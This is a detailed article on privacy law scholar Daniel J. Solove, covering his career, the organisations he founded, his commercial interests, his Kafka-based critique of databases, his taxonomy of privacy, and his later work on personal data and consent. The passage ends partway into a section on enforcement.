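# Daniel J. Solove: his career in privacy law and his turn to artificial intelligence

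## Education, academic posts and the organisations he founded

Daniel J. Solove (born 1972) is an American law professor who specialises in information privacy law, which governs how organisations collect, use, share and secure personal data. He holds the Bernard chair at the George Washington University Law School in Washington, D.C. Law students mostly know him for *Information Privacy Law*, a casebook now in its eighth edition. Privacy scholars cite his work, sometimes to dispute his account of what privacy is. More people have probably taken one of his courses at work, since he also runs TeachPrivacy, a company that sells privacy training to employers. Since 2024 he has written a good deal about artificial intelligence.

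In the United States, the privacy law Solove studies varies by sector. Congress has passed separate statutes for patient records (HIPAA), school and university records (FERPA), banks, and children's data online. Solove explained on the podcast of Red Clover Advisors, a privacy consultancy, that these laws use different terms, such as "personal information", "protected health information" in HIPAA and "education record" in FERPA, and impose different duties. Outside these sectors, the traditional approach is notice and choice, in which a company publishes its data practices and the law treats people who do not opt out as having agreed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces this under its general power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it can bring a deception case against a company that breaks the promises in its own privacy notice.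 California and a growing number of other states have since added broader statutes. American companies may generally use data unless a rule forbids it, whereas the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, requires most organisations that handle personal data to have a legal ground before they process any of it. The GDPR also gives people rights to see, correct and delete what an organisation holds on them.

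### From English literature to privacy law

According to his curriculum vitae (Solove, 2025), Solove studied English literature at Washington University in St. Louis from 1990 to 1994 and law at Yale from 1994 to 1997. At Yale he edited the law journal and won the Field Prize, a university-wide award for scholarly writing, with an article on religious freedom in prisons. He then clerked for Judge Stanley Sporkin of the federal trial court in Washington (1997–98), helping him with research and drafting. After a year as an associate at the law firm Arnold & Porter (1998–99), he clerked for Judge Pamela Ann Rymer of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit (1999–2000). He has continued to work with literature since then. He teaches a course on law and literature, published an article on Melville's *Billy Budd* in 2005, and based his first well-known argument about databases on a comparison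 with Kafka.

He became interested in privacy as a law student in the mid-1990s, when he took an early course on internet law. The commercial internet was just starting, and privacy seemed to him among the least explored of the questions it raised. In the podcast he recalled that when he began teaching in 2000, hardly any law schools offered a course on privacy, and he knew of only a handful of chief privacy officers. He had meant to cover internet law broadly, but each paper he finished gave him ideas for two or three more, and he never got round to the rest of the field.

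His first academic post was at Seton Hall Law School in New Jersey, where he started in 2000. His 2025 CV ends that post in 2004, while the version he circulated a year earlier (Solove, 2024) ends it in 2003; both list him at George Washington from 2004. He became a full professor there in 2006, John Marshall Harlan Research Professor in 2008, and Eugene L. and Barbara A. Bernard Professor of Intellectual Property and Technology Law in 2022. The last two titles are named chairs, which are professorships named after a donor or someone the university wishes to honour. Universities give them to senior scholars as a mark of distinction, often with extra money for salary or research. The move from the first chair to the second raised his standing within the school.

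He still held the Bernard chair in July 2026, according to his biography, *Daniel Solove*, on the website of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group he advises. The newest book it lists is *On Privacy and Technology* (2025). His 2025 CV lists two more, *Protecting Privacy* and *Privacy Law Illuminated*, as works in progress. His article "How to Maintain Our Privacy in the AI Age" is dated June 23, 2026.

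### Drafting principles for the American Law Institute

While at George Washington, Solove was also a senior policy advisor at Hogan Lovells, an international law firm, from 2011 to 2015. From 2013 to 2019 he was a reporter for the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors that publishes model statements of the law. The Institute can't make law, but courts and legislatures borrow from its texts. Its Restatements set out rules that courts already apply, while its Principles lean more towards what the law ought to be and are written for legislatures, agencies and companies as well as judges.

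A reporter drafts the rules and a commentary on them, then revises both through rounds of criticism from advisers and the Institute's council until the members vote. Solove did this for the *Principles of the Law, Data Privacy* with Schwartz, a Berkeley professor and his co-author on the casebook. In 2022 the two published an overview in the *UCLA Law Review* along with the "black letter" text, the rules without the commentary. Data privacy suited the format because the United States had no general federal statute on personal data. There was little settled law to restate, and a model that lawmakers could adopt in whole or in part was more useful.

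Between 2013 and 2015, Solove was simultaneously a professor, a law firm's policy adviser, the head of a training company and a drafter of model privacy rules, and this overlap matters for judging his position.

### The Privacy Law Scholars Conference

The oldest organisation Solove started is the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, which he founded with Chris Hoofnagle of Berkeley. His CV gives 2007 as the founding year, while the conference's guide for newcomers, *New to PLSC?*, gives 2008 as its start. Both are probably right, with planning in 2007 and the first meeting in 2008, since the eleventh annual meeting took place in 2018. Solove helped to organise the conference until 2020.

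Unlike most academic conferences, the Privacy Law Scholars Conference does not have authors present their papers. Participants are expected to have read the draft beforehand. A commentator summarises it in three to five minutes, then spends five to seven minutes on its main strengths and problems. The author may reply briefly. Participants discuss the paper for the rest of the session, turning up a name card when they want to speak, and those who have not yet spoken go first. Nobody may attribute a remark to the person who made it, or cite a draft without the author's permission. The format is meant to catch weaknesses in an argument before a law review publishes it.

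The conference is large for a workshop. The 2018 programme, available through the Privacy Law Scholars Conference's *Historical Dates and Conference Hosts*, lists 78 papers over two days, in eight time slots with nine or ten parallel sessions each. That year's participants included professors and staff from the FTC, Google, Microsoft and Facebook. Solove also brings his own drafts to the conference. In 2018 he and Woodrow Hartzog brought their book on data security, four years before it was published. The programme of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference (2026), held at Indiana University, includes a session on their paper "Privacy as Contract?", in which they argue that treating privacy notices as contracts would be bad for consumers.

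Sponsors help pay for the event, and in 2019 there was a dispute over one of them, Palantir. The data-analysis company, which had military, police and immigration-enforcement customers, had been a sponsor since 2011. At least six of its employees attended in 2018, including a co-author of a paper on oversight of police data tools. In May 2019 the immigrant rights group Mijente published an open letter in which scholars called on the organisers and Berkeley's law school to drop the company. The signatories accepted that the conference's policy gave sponsors no say over its content, but they objected that sponsoring a leading privacy conference improved Palantir's image, whatever happened in the sessions. Some of them had taken part in the conference themselves, including Kendra Albert of Harvard, who had brought a paper the year before.

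The organisers dropped Palantir as a sponsor within days of the meeting. Hoofnagle told reporters that attendees had strongly opposed the sponsorship, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* (2019). In a letter to participants, the organisers praised Palantir for not interfering with the programme but suggested that its presence was itself the problem, as BloombergQuint's *Palantir Dropped by Berkeley Privacy Conference After Complaints* reported. Google and Microsoft were also sponsors that year, and the same report described them as having privacy lapses of their own. Solove was still an organiser, so the decision was partly his, although the letter did not single him out.

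### The training company and the professional events

Solove founded TeachPrivacy in 2010. It grew out of his consulting for companies and their lawyers, which he found haphazard. Privacy officers kept telling him that staff training was a central part of their job, but he thought the courses on the market were dull and written by people who knew neither the law nor how to teach. He began making his own short computer-based lessons, with videos, quizzes and cartoons. TeachPrivacy advertises that he is deeply involved in creating every programme. Some programmes cover general habits, such as collecting no more data than a task needs. Others are for particular roles. A human resources department may need training on HIPAA, while a marketing team needs to learn the rules on commercial email and telephone sales.

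TeachPrivacy reports hundreds of client organisations. A 2025 company brochure names American Airlines, Best Buy, Wells Fargo and Boston Children's Hospital among them, and advertises more than 150 current courses. Solove's CV gives a figure of more than 180, which might include retired courses. Neither source gives revenue or the number of people trained, so the size of the business is hard to judge except by its client list.

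The Privacy Law Salon followed in 2011. It holds annual roundtables, which seem somewhat like seminars, judging by the reading lists that the Privacy + Security Academy posts for them. The list for a September 2024 meeting in Washington included Solove's article on AI and privacy and a comparison of Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's technology policies. Two related ventures began in 2012. A Salon roundtable on health data ran until 2014, and a conference on privacy in higher education ran until 2016.

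The Privacy+Security Academy dates from 2014 and provides education and events for people who work in the field. Privacy + Security Academy's *Information Privacy Law Online Courses* describes one-hour introductory courses by Solove and Schwartz, with readings, a quiz and a certificate that both professors sign. The Academy's main event is the Privacy+Security Forum, which the two have organised in Washington every autumn since 2015, with a spring edition since 2018. Solove's stated aim was to bring together privacy lawyers and security engineers, who tend to work separately even in the same company. The 2015 Forum had about 500 participants and 200 speakers, according to TeachPrivacy's *Daniel J. Solove*, a company biography. TeachPrivacy's *Privacy+Security Forum* (2025) advertised over 60 sessions and more than 900 attendees for November 2025. These are the organiser's own figures, but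 the growth is plausible for an event where lawyers can earn the continuing-education credits that most state bars require.

The Privacy + Security Forum also has sponsors. Privacy + Security Academy's *Thought Leadership* lists AT&T, Baker McKenzie and Arnold & Porter, where Solove once worked, among those for autumn 2025. The Academy tells prospective speakers not to plan a sales pitch or fill a panel from a single organisation, but sponsors can still speak. Greenberg Traurig's *Privacy + Security Forum, Fall Academy 2026* (2026) announced that the law firm would sponsor the November 2026 meeting and that two of its lawyers would speak there.

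### His commercial interests

Solove openly sells compliance training in the field he studies. GW Law's profile, *Daniel Justin Solove*, mentions TeachPrivacy in its first paragraph, and so does his EPIC biography. The university also reports that he has been a consultant or expert witness in many prominent privacy cases involving large companies and celebrities. His CV lists Supreme Court cases in which he helped draft briefs for outside parties, but none of the cases in which he gave expert evidence, so a reader cannot tell which side hired him.

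Solove has a financial interest in privacy regulation. On the podcast he described compliance as the minimum purpose of training, because some privacy laws require companies to train their staff. Each new law of that kind enlarges the market for his courses, and as a scholar he recommends what new laws should contain. But he criticizes the privacy notices and consent forms that compliance departments produce in much of his scholarship, so it would be too simple to read it as salesmanship. The heavier duties he would put on companies instead would presumably require training too. He also sits on the advisory boards of EPIC and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaign for stronger privacy protection, so not all his outside ties are to business.

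### Citations and rankings

Solove's CV opens with the claim that he is the most cited legal scholar born after 1970. The source is Fred Shapiro's *The Most-Cited Legal Scholars Revisited* (2021), which counted law review citations to the books and articles of American legal scholars. Solove ranked first among those born in 1970 or later, with 4,656 citations. Orin Kerr, a former colleague at George Washington (GW Law, 2022), came second with 3,875, and the third scholar had about half of Solove's total.

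Solove's lead is too wide to be explained by Shapiro's method alone, but the method does help him. Shapiro gave every co-author full credit for a joint work, which favours Solove because he collaborates often, and he included self-citations and hostile citations. He also warned that such counts get more weight than they deserve because they are so convenient. The age limit matters too, because the fiftieth scholar on Shapiro's all-time list had 7,629 citations, well above Solove's figure. An undated ranking by the legal database HeinOnline, which has no age limit, puts Solove twelfth out of a hundred authors.

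Other measures are self-reported. Solove wrote in his 2024 CV that he ranked first among all scholars of law and technology, and in his 2025 CV that he ranked second over the previous five years, but he did not name the study behind either claim. He also reports more than 28,000 citations on Google Scholar, which covers far more than law reviews. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose advisory board he joined in 2008, has selected nine of his articles for an award. His board seat makes the award a less independent sign of merit than the citation counts, though it does not show that the choices were unfair.

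The CV also lists two citations in US Supreme Court opinions. "A Taxonomy of Privacy" was cited in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of records about doctors' prescriptions. "Fourth Amendment Pragmatism" was cited in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where the Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's past location from mobile phone records. Solove does not say which justice cited him in either case, or on what point, so it is unclear whether the citations come from majority opinions, which would be much stronger evidence of influence, or from dissents.

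## What privacy is: the Kafka comparison, the taxonomy and the early books

### Orwell, Kafka and the database

Solove published his first influential article, *Privacy and Power*, in July 2001, while he was at Seton Hall. American companies and government agencies had spent decades building computer databases about people. Critics usually compared the danger to Big Brother, the figurehead of the government that watches everyone in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Solove (2001) collected examples of this comparison from journalists, politicians and judges, including Justice William O. Douglas, who wrote in 1974 that Americans lived in "an Orwellian age". Scholars who noticed that businesses held much of the data kept the comparison and spoke of "Little Brothers".

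Solove agreed that Orwell's novel describes some privacy problems well, but he thought it was a poor guide to databases. Someone who starts from Orwell expects a privacy violation to involve a watcher or an exposed secret, and to cause the victim fear, self-censorship, embarrassment or a damaged reputation. A shop's purchase records rarely fit this description, since most entries are dull and few customers change what they buy because of them.

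Solove found a closer match in Franz Kafka's *The Trial*. Officials arrest its hero, Josef K., without telling him why, and he spends the book trying and failing to find out what is in the court's file on him and what the court wants. Solove thought organisations treated the people in their databases in a similar way. They combine records into profiles, use the profiles to make decisions about people, make careless mistakes, and give those people no real part in the process. The harm is powerlessness, which comes more from indifference than malice.

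One of the article's footnotes illustrates the difference, perhaps by accident. In 1994 a congressman complained of an "Orwellian nightmare" in which credit bureaus sent out reports containing errors without consumers knowing. His example is much closer to Kafka, because lenders had wrong information about consumers who had no way to find out, and nobody was spying on them.

The choice of novel matters because it affects what judges and lawmakers look for. Those thinking of Orwell ask whether anyone uncovered something hidden. The US Supreme Court reasoned this way in the 1970s, when it held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the numbers they dial, since the bank or telephone company already has them. Solove called this the "secrecy paradigm" in *The Digital Person* (2004), the book that grew out of the article. Those thinking of Kafka would ask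 what an organisation does with a file after collecting it, whether the person can see and correct it, and who answers for mistakes. The book also covered public records and police access to company files. Police access raises Orwell's concern about surveillance again, because a government that can request files from companies needs to do less watching of its own.

Before the paper was published, *The Daily Princetonian* (2001) asked two Princeton professors about it, and both criticised the comparison. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, thought neither novel was a perfect analogy and worried that mixing literature with technology would confuse the policy debate. Stanley Corngold, who taught courses on Kafka, saw no parallel between online privacy and the incidents in *The Trial*. The incidents do differ, since K. is executed and most people in a marketing database never notice any effect.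 But Solove was borrowing the relationship between a person and an office that holds a file on them, and that part of the comparison still holds. Zimmer (2005), reviewing the book for *Ethics and Information Technology*, centred his account on the contrast between the two novels. Solove has kept using the Kafka comparison, most recently in Solove and Hartzog (2024), which argues that giving individuals more control over their data is the wrong cure for the powerlessness it describes.

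### Why he gave up on defining privacy

Solove argued in *Conceptualizing Privacy* (2002) that different privacy problems, such as those Orwell and Kafka describe, may not share any single feature, and that looking for one had held the field back.

Solove begins his argument with the method of earlier writers, who looked for a set of features common to all privacy matters and found in nothing else. He sorted their proposals into six groups: the right to be let alone, limited access to the self, secrecy, control over personal information, personhood, and intimacy.

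He then argued that each of these definitions is too broad or too narrow, and sometimes both. "The right to be let alone", which Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis made famous in 1890, is too broad. The philosopher Anita Allen had pointed out that even a punch in the nose would violate it. Secrecy is too narrow, because people care who sees their bank statements even though the bank has already seen them. Control over information leaves out laws against contraception, which American courts have treated as a privacy matter although they mainly concern a decision rather than data. A definition wide enough to cover all these cases would be so vague that it would cover nearly everything.

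Solove concluded that the method itself was at fault, and he took an alternative from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that no single feature is common to everything we call a game. Chess and football both have winners, while football and a child's game of bouncing a ball against a wall both involve a ball. Games are connected by overlapping similarities, just as relatives may share a nose or a way of walking without all sharing any one trait. Solove argued that privacy problems form a family in the same way. Blackmail is like disclosure because both involve damaging information, and disclosure is like spreading a falsehood because both change how others see a person. A ban on contraception and a badly secured server have very little in common, but each resembles other members of the family.

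If privacy has no common core, a judge or legislator will learn more by starting from a particular problem and asking which activity it disrupts and how much that activity is worth. Privacy therefore has no fixed value. Protecting a patient's conversations with a therapist may matter far more than protecting a shopper's taste in biscuits.

The step from "every definition so far has failed" to "no definition can work" is an induction, and a future definition could prove it wrong. The appeal to Wittgenstein also doesn't settle which resemblances count, and someone has to decide, because almost any two things resemble each other in some respect. Solove's critics have concentrated on this second problem.

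### The taxonomy

The 2002 article said that privacy consists of many related things but, as Solove admitted on his blog, did not say what they were. He published his list four years later in *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (Solove, 2006). The best-known list until then was by William Prosser, a scholar of tort law (the law of civil wrongs), who reviewed more than 300 court cases in 1960 and found four kinds of privacy claim: intrusion, public disclosure of private facts, putting someone in a false light, and appropriation of their name or likeness. Solove argued that new technologies had produced many harms that Prosser's four did not cover. He included a problem if it had "achieved a significant degree of social recognition", and he looked for evidence in history, philosophy and politics as well as law, although he relied on law most.

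The taxonomy sorts sixteen problems into four groups. The first three cover the collection, processing and dissemination of data. The fourth covers direct interference with a person's life, which need not involve data.

| Group | Problem | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Information collection | Surveillance | Watching, listening to or recording someone |
| | Interrogation | Pressing someone for information |
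| Information processing | Aggregation | Combining scattered pieces of data about a person |
| | Identification | Linking data to a particular person |
| | Insecurity | Failing to protect stored data from leaks and misuse |
| | Secondary use | Using data for a new purpose without consent |
| | Exclusion | Keeping people from knowing about their data or having a say in its use |
| Information dissemination | Breach of confidentiality | Breaking a promise to keep information confidential |
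| | Disclosure | Revealing true information that affects how others judge a person |
| | Exposure | Revealing someone's nudity, grief or bodily functions |
| | Increased accessibility | Making available information easier to reach |
| | Blackmail | Threatening to reveal information |
| | Appropriation | Using someone's identity for one's own ends |
| | Distortion | Spreading false or misleading information about someone |
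| Invasion | Intrusion | Disturbing someone's peace or solitude |
| | Decisional interference | Government meddling in private decisions |

When a pharmacy records every purchase made with a loyalty card, that is a form of surveillance. Joining the purchases to data bought from another company is aggregation, and attaching the result to a name is identification. If the pharmacy collected the data to give discounts and then lets an insurer use it to set premiums, that is secondary use. It is also a breach of confidentiality if the pharmacy had promised not to share the data. A customer who can't see her profile suffers exclusion. If the profile lists her as diabetic because she collects her father's prescriptions, that is distortion. Poor security is a problem even before anyone steals the data.

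These problems need different remedies. Encryption helps against theft but does nothing about the insurer. A right to correct the record helps with the diabetes mistake but not with the tracking. A law written to address only one of these problems will miss the rest. In *Against Privacy Essentialism*, Solove (2026) criticises California's consumer privacy statute and the many state laws modelled on it for this, because they concentrate on companies selling or sharing data and do much less about what a company collects and uses itself.

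The taxonomy can also explain why public information may still need protection. In 1989 the Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in the criminal histories that the FBI compiles, even though much of the information was already in courthouse files around the country. It saw "a vast difference" between scattered papers and a single computerised summary. Solove calls this combining of information aggregation. He thinks the Court did not apply the same idea to police searches until *Carpenter* in 2018.

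*Understanding Privacy* (2008) reworked the 2002 and 2006 articles, with parts of another on disclosure, into a single theory. Solove now thinks "taxonomy" was the wrong word for his list. He prefers an early title, "A Cartography of Privacy", because he was mapping a changing landscape rather than sorting items into permanent categories.

### Gossip and the "nothing to hide" argument

*The Future of Reputation* (2007) took up the dissemination group, when blogs and social networks were new. It opens with a young woman on the Seoul subway who refused to clean up after her dog. Another passenger posted photographs of her, and strangers identified and shamed her online. Solove argued that the free flow of information online can make people less free. Gossip used to fade and mostly stayed among people who knew the person, but a permanent, searchable record makes it harder to outgrow a mistake.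 He wanted the law to protect some privacy in public and to strengthen duties of confidentiality between people who share secrets, with lawsuits as a last resort.

Solove's proposals raise a free speech problem. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, had argued in 2000 that privacy rules that stop people from speaking about others are hard to defend under the First Amendment unless they rest on a contract. Solove's proposal on confidentiality withstands this objection better than his wider claim about privacy in public, because someone who accepts a confidence has usually made at least an implied promise, while a stranger with a camera on the subway has not.

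*Nothing to Hide* (2011) answered people who say that government surveillance only threatens wrongdoers. Solove thought the common reply, that everyone has something to hide, conceded too much because it accepts that privacy is about concealing bad or embarrassing things. He granted that many people don't mind officials knowing which hotels they stay in or what they drink, as Thorne noted in a blog post on the essay version of the argument. Orwell's novel is little help against someone who doesn't mind being watched, so Solove went back to Kafka. The problems Kafka depicted "often do not result in inhibition", according to a passage quoted in The Dish's *Kafka* (2011).

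His reply uses the taxonomy to describe privacy problems that affect people who have done nothing wrong. A woman buys a book about cancer and, separately, a wig. Each purchase reveals little by itself, but together they suggest an illness she may have told nobody about (aggregation). A man buys books on making methamphetamine because he is writing a novel about it, and the police draw the wrong conclusion (distortion). If the government then puts him on a list he can't see or challenge, he also faces exclusion.

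In the book, Solove also criticised judges' tendency to weigh the whole value of a security programme against one person's wish to be left alone, when the choice is often between the same programme with and without a warrant requirement. His examples refute the claim that surveillance can harm only the guilty, but they don't show how often it harms innocent people. A defender of a particular programme could therefore accept every example and still think the risk worth taking.

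### How other scholars received the theory

The taxonomy was well received from the start. In *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a 2005 post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, a colleague of Solove's found the draft interesting because he thought the word "privacy" usually shed "more heat than light". In 2017 Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues called it "arguably the most-cited and best-known classification in recent privacy literature". Jason Cronk based the harms chapter of his handbook for privacy engineers on it. This is better evidence of the taxonomy's influence than the praise from Citron and Hartzog, which Solove also cites, since both have written with him.

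David Sklansky doubted that Solove had won the argument, writing in 2014 that most privacy scholars still treated control over information as the core of privacy. Solove calls this inaccurate and says Sklansky cited nobody writing after 1990 in support. But such scholars do exist, since *Distinguishing Privacy Law* (Angel and Calo, 2024) lists definitions from 1992, 1998 and 2000 under "control".

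### The dispute with Calo and Angel

The main objection to Solove's theory is that it has no boundaries. Ryan Calo, then a research fellow at Stanford, raised it in *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (Calo, 2010), which he brought to the 2010 Privacy Law Scholars Conference. He complained that under Solove's approach nobody could show that a harm was *not* a privacy harm, and that a new harm would not count until the right authorities talked about it. He wanted a "limiting principle" for ruling privacy harms out and a "rule of recognition" for spotting new ones. He compared a court that calls every harm a privacy harm to a doctor who treats heartburn as a burn, which may make the patient feel better for a while but is the wrong treatment. His main example was the Supreme Court's decision to strike down a ban on contraception in the name of marital privacy, when the real issue was arguably liberty.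 His own proposal covered the unwanted feeling of being observed and the unexpected or forced use of information against a person.

Calo returned to the subject with María Angel, a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington. Angel and Calo accept that the taxonomy helped the field to grow, but they argue that social recognition is a bad test of what belongs in it. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum wrote about biased computer systems in 1996, and in 1999 other scholars described how firms exploit consumers' irrational habits. Solove's 2006 list included neither discrimination nor manipulation, but both appear in the typology of privacy harms that he and Citron published in 2022. Angel and Calo argue that the problems had existed all along and that privacy scholars had simply started to discuss them more. They ask whose discussion counts as social recognition, and how much of it is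 enough.

They also see two practical drawbacks to the theory. First, a court can belittle a harm by labelling it "privacy". Their example is *Dobbs* (2022), in which the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion and remarked that the Constitution does not mention privacy. Second, counting more problems as privacy problems creates more conflicts between them. For example, checking a hiring algorithm for bias may require access to applicants' personal data. If bias and access are both privacy problems, they say, the theory offers no way to choose between them. They suggest that a privacy problem should involve an observation that exposes people to an unbalanced information relationship and leaves them vulnerable or powerless.

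Solove called this "privacy essentialism", a return to the search for a core. The label is a little unfair, because Angel and Calo had expressly said they were not asking for a single definition. But they also wrote that a problem "must" meet their three conditions, and such a requirement works much like a definition.

His best argument is against those conditions. If "observation" means watching or gathering data, the test leaves out disclosure, which almost everyone counts as a privacy problem. It would probably also leave out a man who posts his ex-wife's secrets online, since former spouses know a lot about each other and their relationship may be balanced. If "observation" means doing anything with data, the test excludes hardly anything. Another critic, Jeffrey Bellin, had defined privacy in 2021 as the ability to prevent disclosure. Critics have therefore proposed both observation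 and disclosure as the core of privacy, and Solove's list includes both.

Deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people, are a harder case because they reveal no true facts and need not involve watching anyone. Solove classes most of them as distortion, because they mislead others about a person, and as appropriation, because they use that person's identity. Benjamin Sobel objected that a clearly labelled fake misleads nobody. Solove answers that a labelled pornographic fake is still appropriation, because it turns someone into entertainment against their will. The answer is persuasive, but it also shows how much freedom the method gives its user, who can often move a case that doesn't fit one category into another.

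Solove seems right that conflicts between kinds of privacy would remain even if one of them were no longer called privacy. A court would still have to weigh bias against access to data, just as it has to settle conflicts between one person's freedom of speech and another's. But he goes too far when he writes that he can't think of a case in which a broad idea of privacy led to less protection, and that Angel and Calo gave no examples. They did give *Dobbs*, although it is a weak example. *Roe v. Wade* had tied abortion to privacy in 1973, long before the taxonomy, and the *Dobbs* majority also rejected the claim that the Constitution's protection of liberty covers abortion, so a different label would probably not have saved the right.

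A broad concept of privacy can also do harm by giving privacy agencies questions outside their expertise. In *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone's Detriment*, Goldman objects to a California law on the design of online services for children. He considers it a sweeping social regulation presented as a privacy law and assigned to a privacy agency with no expertise in the subject. Solove replies that privacy experts are competent to address at least the parts of a question that have privacy implications. That doesn't fully answer Goldman, who is worried about the other parts.

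Solove says that much of the disagreement is about how much should depend on the word "privacy". He thinks the word can do little more than group related problems. Yet his own evidence that narrow definitions are dangerous comes largely from cases in which the outcome depended on the word, because judges held that something was not private and so gave it no protection. He has argued elsewhere that courts should stop asking about privacy in search cases and ask whether the search was reasonable. Until they do, a lawyer needs some argument for why a practice counts as a privacy problem. Solove's method of reasoning by analogy, as judges do with precedents, gives a lawyer a way to argue for including something new. It helps much less with keeping a claim out, which was Calo's question in 2010.

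Angel and Calo treat the late arrival of manipulation as proof that the test follows academic fashion. Solove considers it a success, because scholars noticed a likeness and legislatures then began to restrict manipulative website designs in their privacy laws. He accepts that the 2006 list is out of date and says that if he rewrote it, he would keep most of the sixteen problems, split some and probably add more.

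## Consent, harm and enforcement: the work with Schwartz, Citron and Hartzog

A practice can appear on Solove's list of privacy problems and still be lawful in the United States, because the statutes may not cover the data or the person may have agreed to the practice. Even when a company breaks the law, the FTC may not have time to pursue the case, and a court may refuse to hear a private lawsuit because the person can't show an injury. Since 2011 Solove has written a great deal about these obstacles, much of it with Schwartz, Citron or Hartzog.

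### Personal data

Paul Schwartz, Solove's co-author on *Information Privacy Law*, compares American and European privacy law. Their book is a casebook, which teaches law through edited court opinions and statutes, with notes and questions. Solove published the first edition in 2003 with Marc Rotenberg, then the director of EPIC, and Schwartz joined for the second. Privacy courses were still rare, so the book's choice of cases probably helped determine what they covered. Solove also lists four narrower casebooks with Schwartz, all updated in 2024, on consumer data, European law, the media, and policing and national security. His textbook also includes an excerpt from Calo's attack on the taxonomy.

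Most privacy statutes apply only to personally identifiable information, or PII. In *The PII Problem*, Schwartz and Solove (2011) pointed out that American law had no single definition of PII, and that many of its definitions covered only data already linked to a particular person. This benefited advertisers, who could track someone's browsing, build a detailed profile and choose advertisements to match it, while truthfully saying they held no names. Meanwhile, computer scientists had found ways to match nameless records to people. Paul Ohm, another law professor, concluded that the law should abandon the concept of PII.

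Schwartz and Solove thought privacy law still needed the concept of personally identifiable information. They proposed sorting data by the risk that someone will link it to a person, with different duties at each level of risk.

| Category | Risk of a link to a person | Duties on the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Identified | The data singles someone out, or a link is significantly probable | Limits on collection, use and disclosure; accuracy; notice, access and correction; openness; security |
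| Identifiable | A link is possible but not significantly probable | Security, openness and careful handling, including by third parties |
| Non-identifiable | Remote | None |

European law treated identified and identifiable data alike, but Schwartz and Solove thought it should distinguish between them. A company can't show people their files without working out whose files they are, so a right of access to nameless data could force it to identify everyone in the database. Equal treatment also gives companies less reason to remove names, since their duties stay the same. The GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016, kept the single category but met the first objection by excusing companies from identifying people merely to answer their requests.

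The scheme depends on hard predictions about how long a company will keep the data, what technology will come along and how much anyone would gain from making the link. Ohm had compared the search for identifying data to whack-a-mole. Schwartz and Solove replied that courts already work with open standards, such as reasonable care in accident cases. But a jury in an accident case knows there was an accident, whereas people may never learn that someone has matched them to a nameless record. Schwartz and Solove partly allowed for this by asking companies to keep track of some identifiable data after sharing it, such as records for medical research.

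### Consent

When a statute covers the data, a person's consent usually makes its use lawful. This leaves individuals with work such as reading notices, deciding whether to agree and exercising data rights, which Solove (2013) named privacy self-management in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*. The approach lets lawmakers avoid deciding which uses of data are good or bad. It "takes refuge in consent", he wrote in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013).

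People rarely read privacy notices, and they are poor at judging distant risks. Solove thought that even a careful, well-informed person would fail to manage their own privacy, because too many organisations hold data on each of us to deal with one by one. Harm also often comes from combining data. The woman in *Nothing to Hide* who bought a wig and a book about cancer had no particular reason to refuse either sale, but together the purchases could suggest that she was being treated for cancer. People deciding for themselves also tend to overlook the value of privacy to everyone else.

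Some economists and lawyers instead conclude from the same behaviour that people may not value privacy much, since they say they value it but give their data away for very little. Solove answered this "privacy paradox" in a 2021 article. According to Public Citizen's *Dan Solove takes on the privacy paradox*, he considers it a leap in logic to infer how much people value privacy in general from one decision about particular data. Someone who gives a shop an email address for a discount has judged one small risk, perhaps wrongly.

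One remedy is for the state to decide which uses of data to allow, but a ban would override the choice of people who want to trade their data for discounts or free services, and would do so more directly than a misleading notice does. Solove called this the consent dilemma. In 2013 he suggested ways to ease it, including more rules about what companies may later do with data, whatever people first agreed to, but he did not think he had solved it. In 2024 he wrote that he had "finally made a breakthrough", in an email quoted in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024).

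In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) stops trying to make consent real. He starts from the philosopher Heidi Hurd's remark that consent works "moral magic", turning a trespass into a dinner party. He thinks most privacy consent doesn't deserve this power. Under notice and choice, the law infers agreement from silence. The GDPR requires people to say yes, but they click "accept" on a cookie banner to dismiss it, which gives the company a record of express consent and may embolden it to do more with the data. Solove would treat most consent as "murky", a weak permission that regulators can cancel if the organisation breaches any of four duties.

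Suppose a running app asks for its users' location. The company's first duty is to obtain consent in a way that suits the risk. A notice might be enough for a harmless use, but a dangerous one would need a warning that makes people stop and think. The second duty is to respect reasonable expectations. Users expect the app to map their runs, but if they would not reasonably expect it to sell their routes to an insurer, disclosing the sale in the notice wouldn't make it valid. The third is loyalty, which means putting users' interests before the company's. Solove thinks this would rule out most clauses that take away the right to sue. The fourth is to avoid unreasonable risk to users or society.

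Solove wants companies to feel uncertain, "like walking a minefield", because people whose data they hold are at risk too. That is hard on a small firm that wants to follow the law but can't find out in advance whether its customers' consent counts. The duty of loyalty is a bigger difficulty. Solove wants people to remain free to swap data for free services, but a business that depends on advertising can't easily put its users first. Strict enforcement of the duty would end many of the bargains that consent was supposed to protect, while loose enforcement might change little. He denies that he is bringing in the "nanny state through the backdoor", and compares his approach to car regulation, which lets buyers choose among models that all meet a safety standard. On that view, the duties would provide most of the protection, and people would use consent only to choose among the options the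 duties allow.

### Enforcement

Solove accepts that murky consent would need rigorous enforcement. He has worked on enforcement mostly with Woodrow Hartzog, who was training to be an intellectual property lawyer at George Washington when he took Solove's privacy course in 2004. Hartzog now teaches at Boston University.

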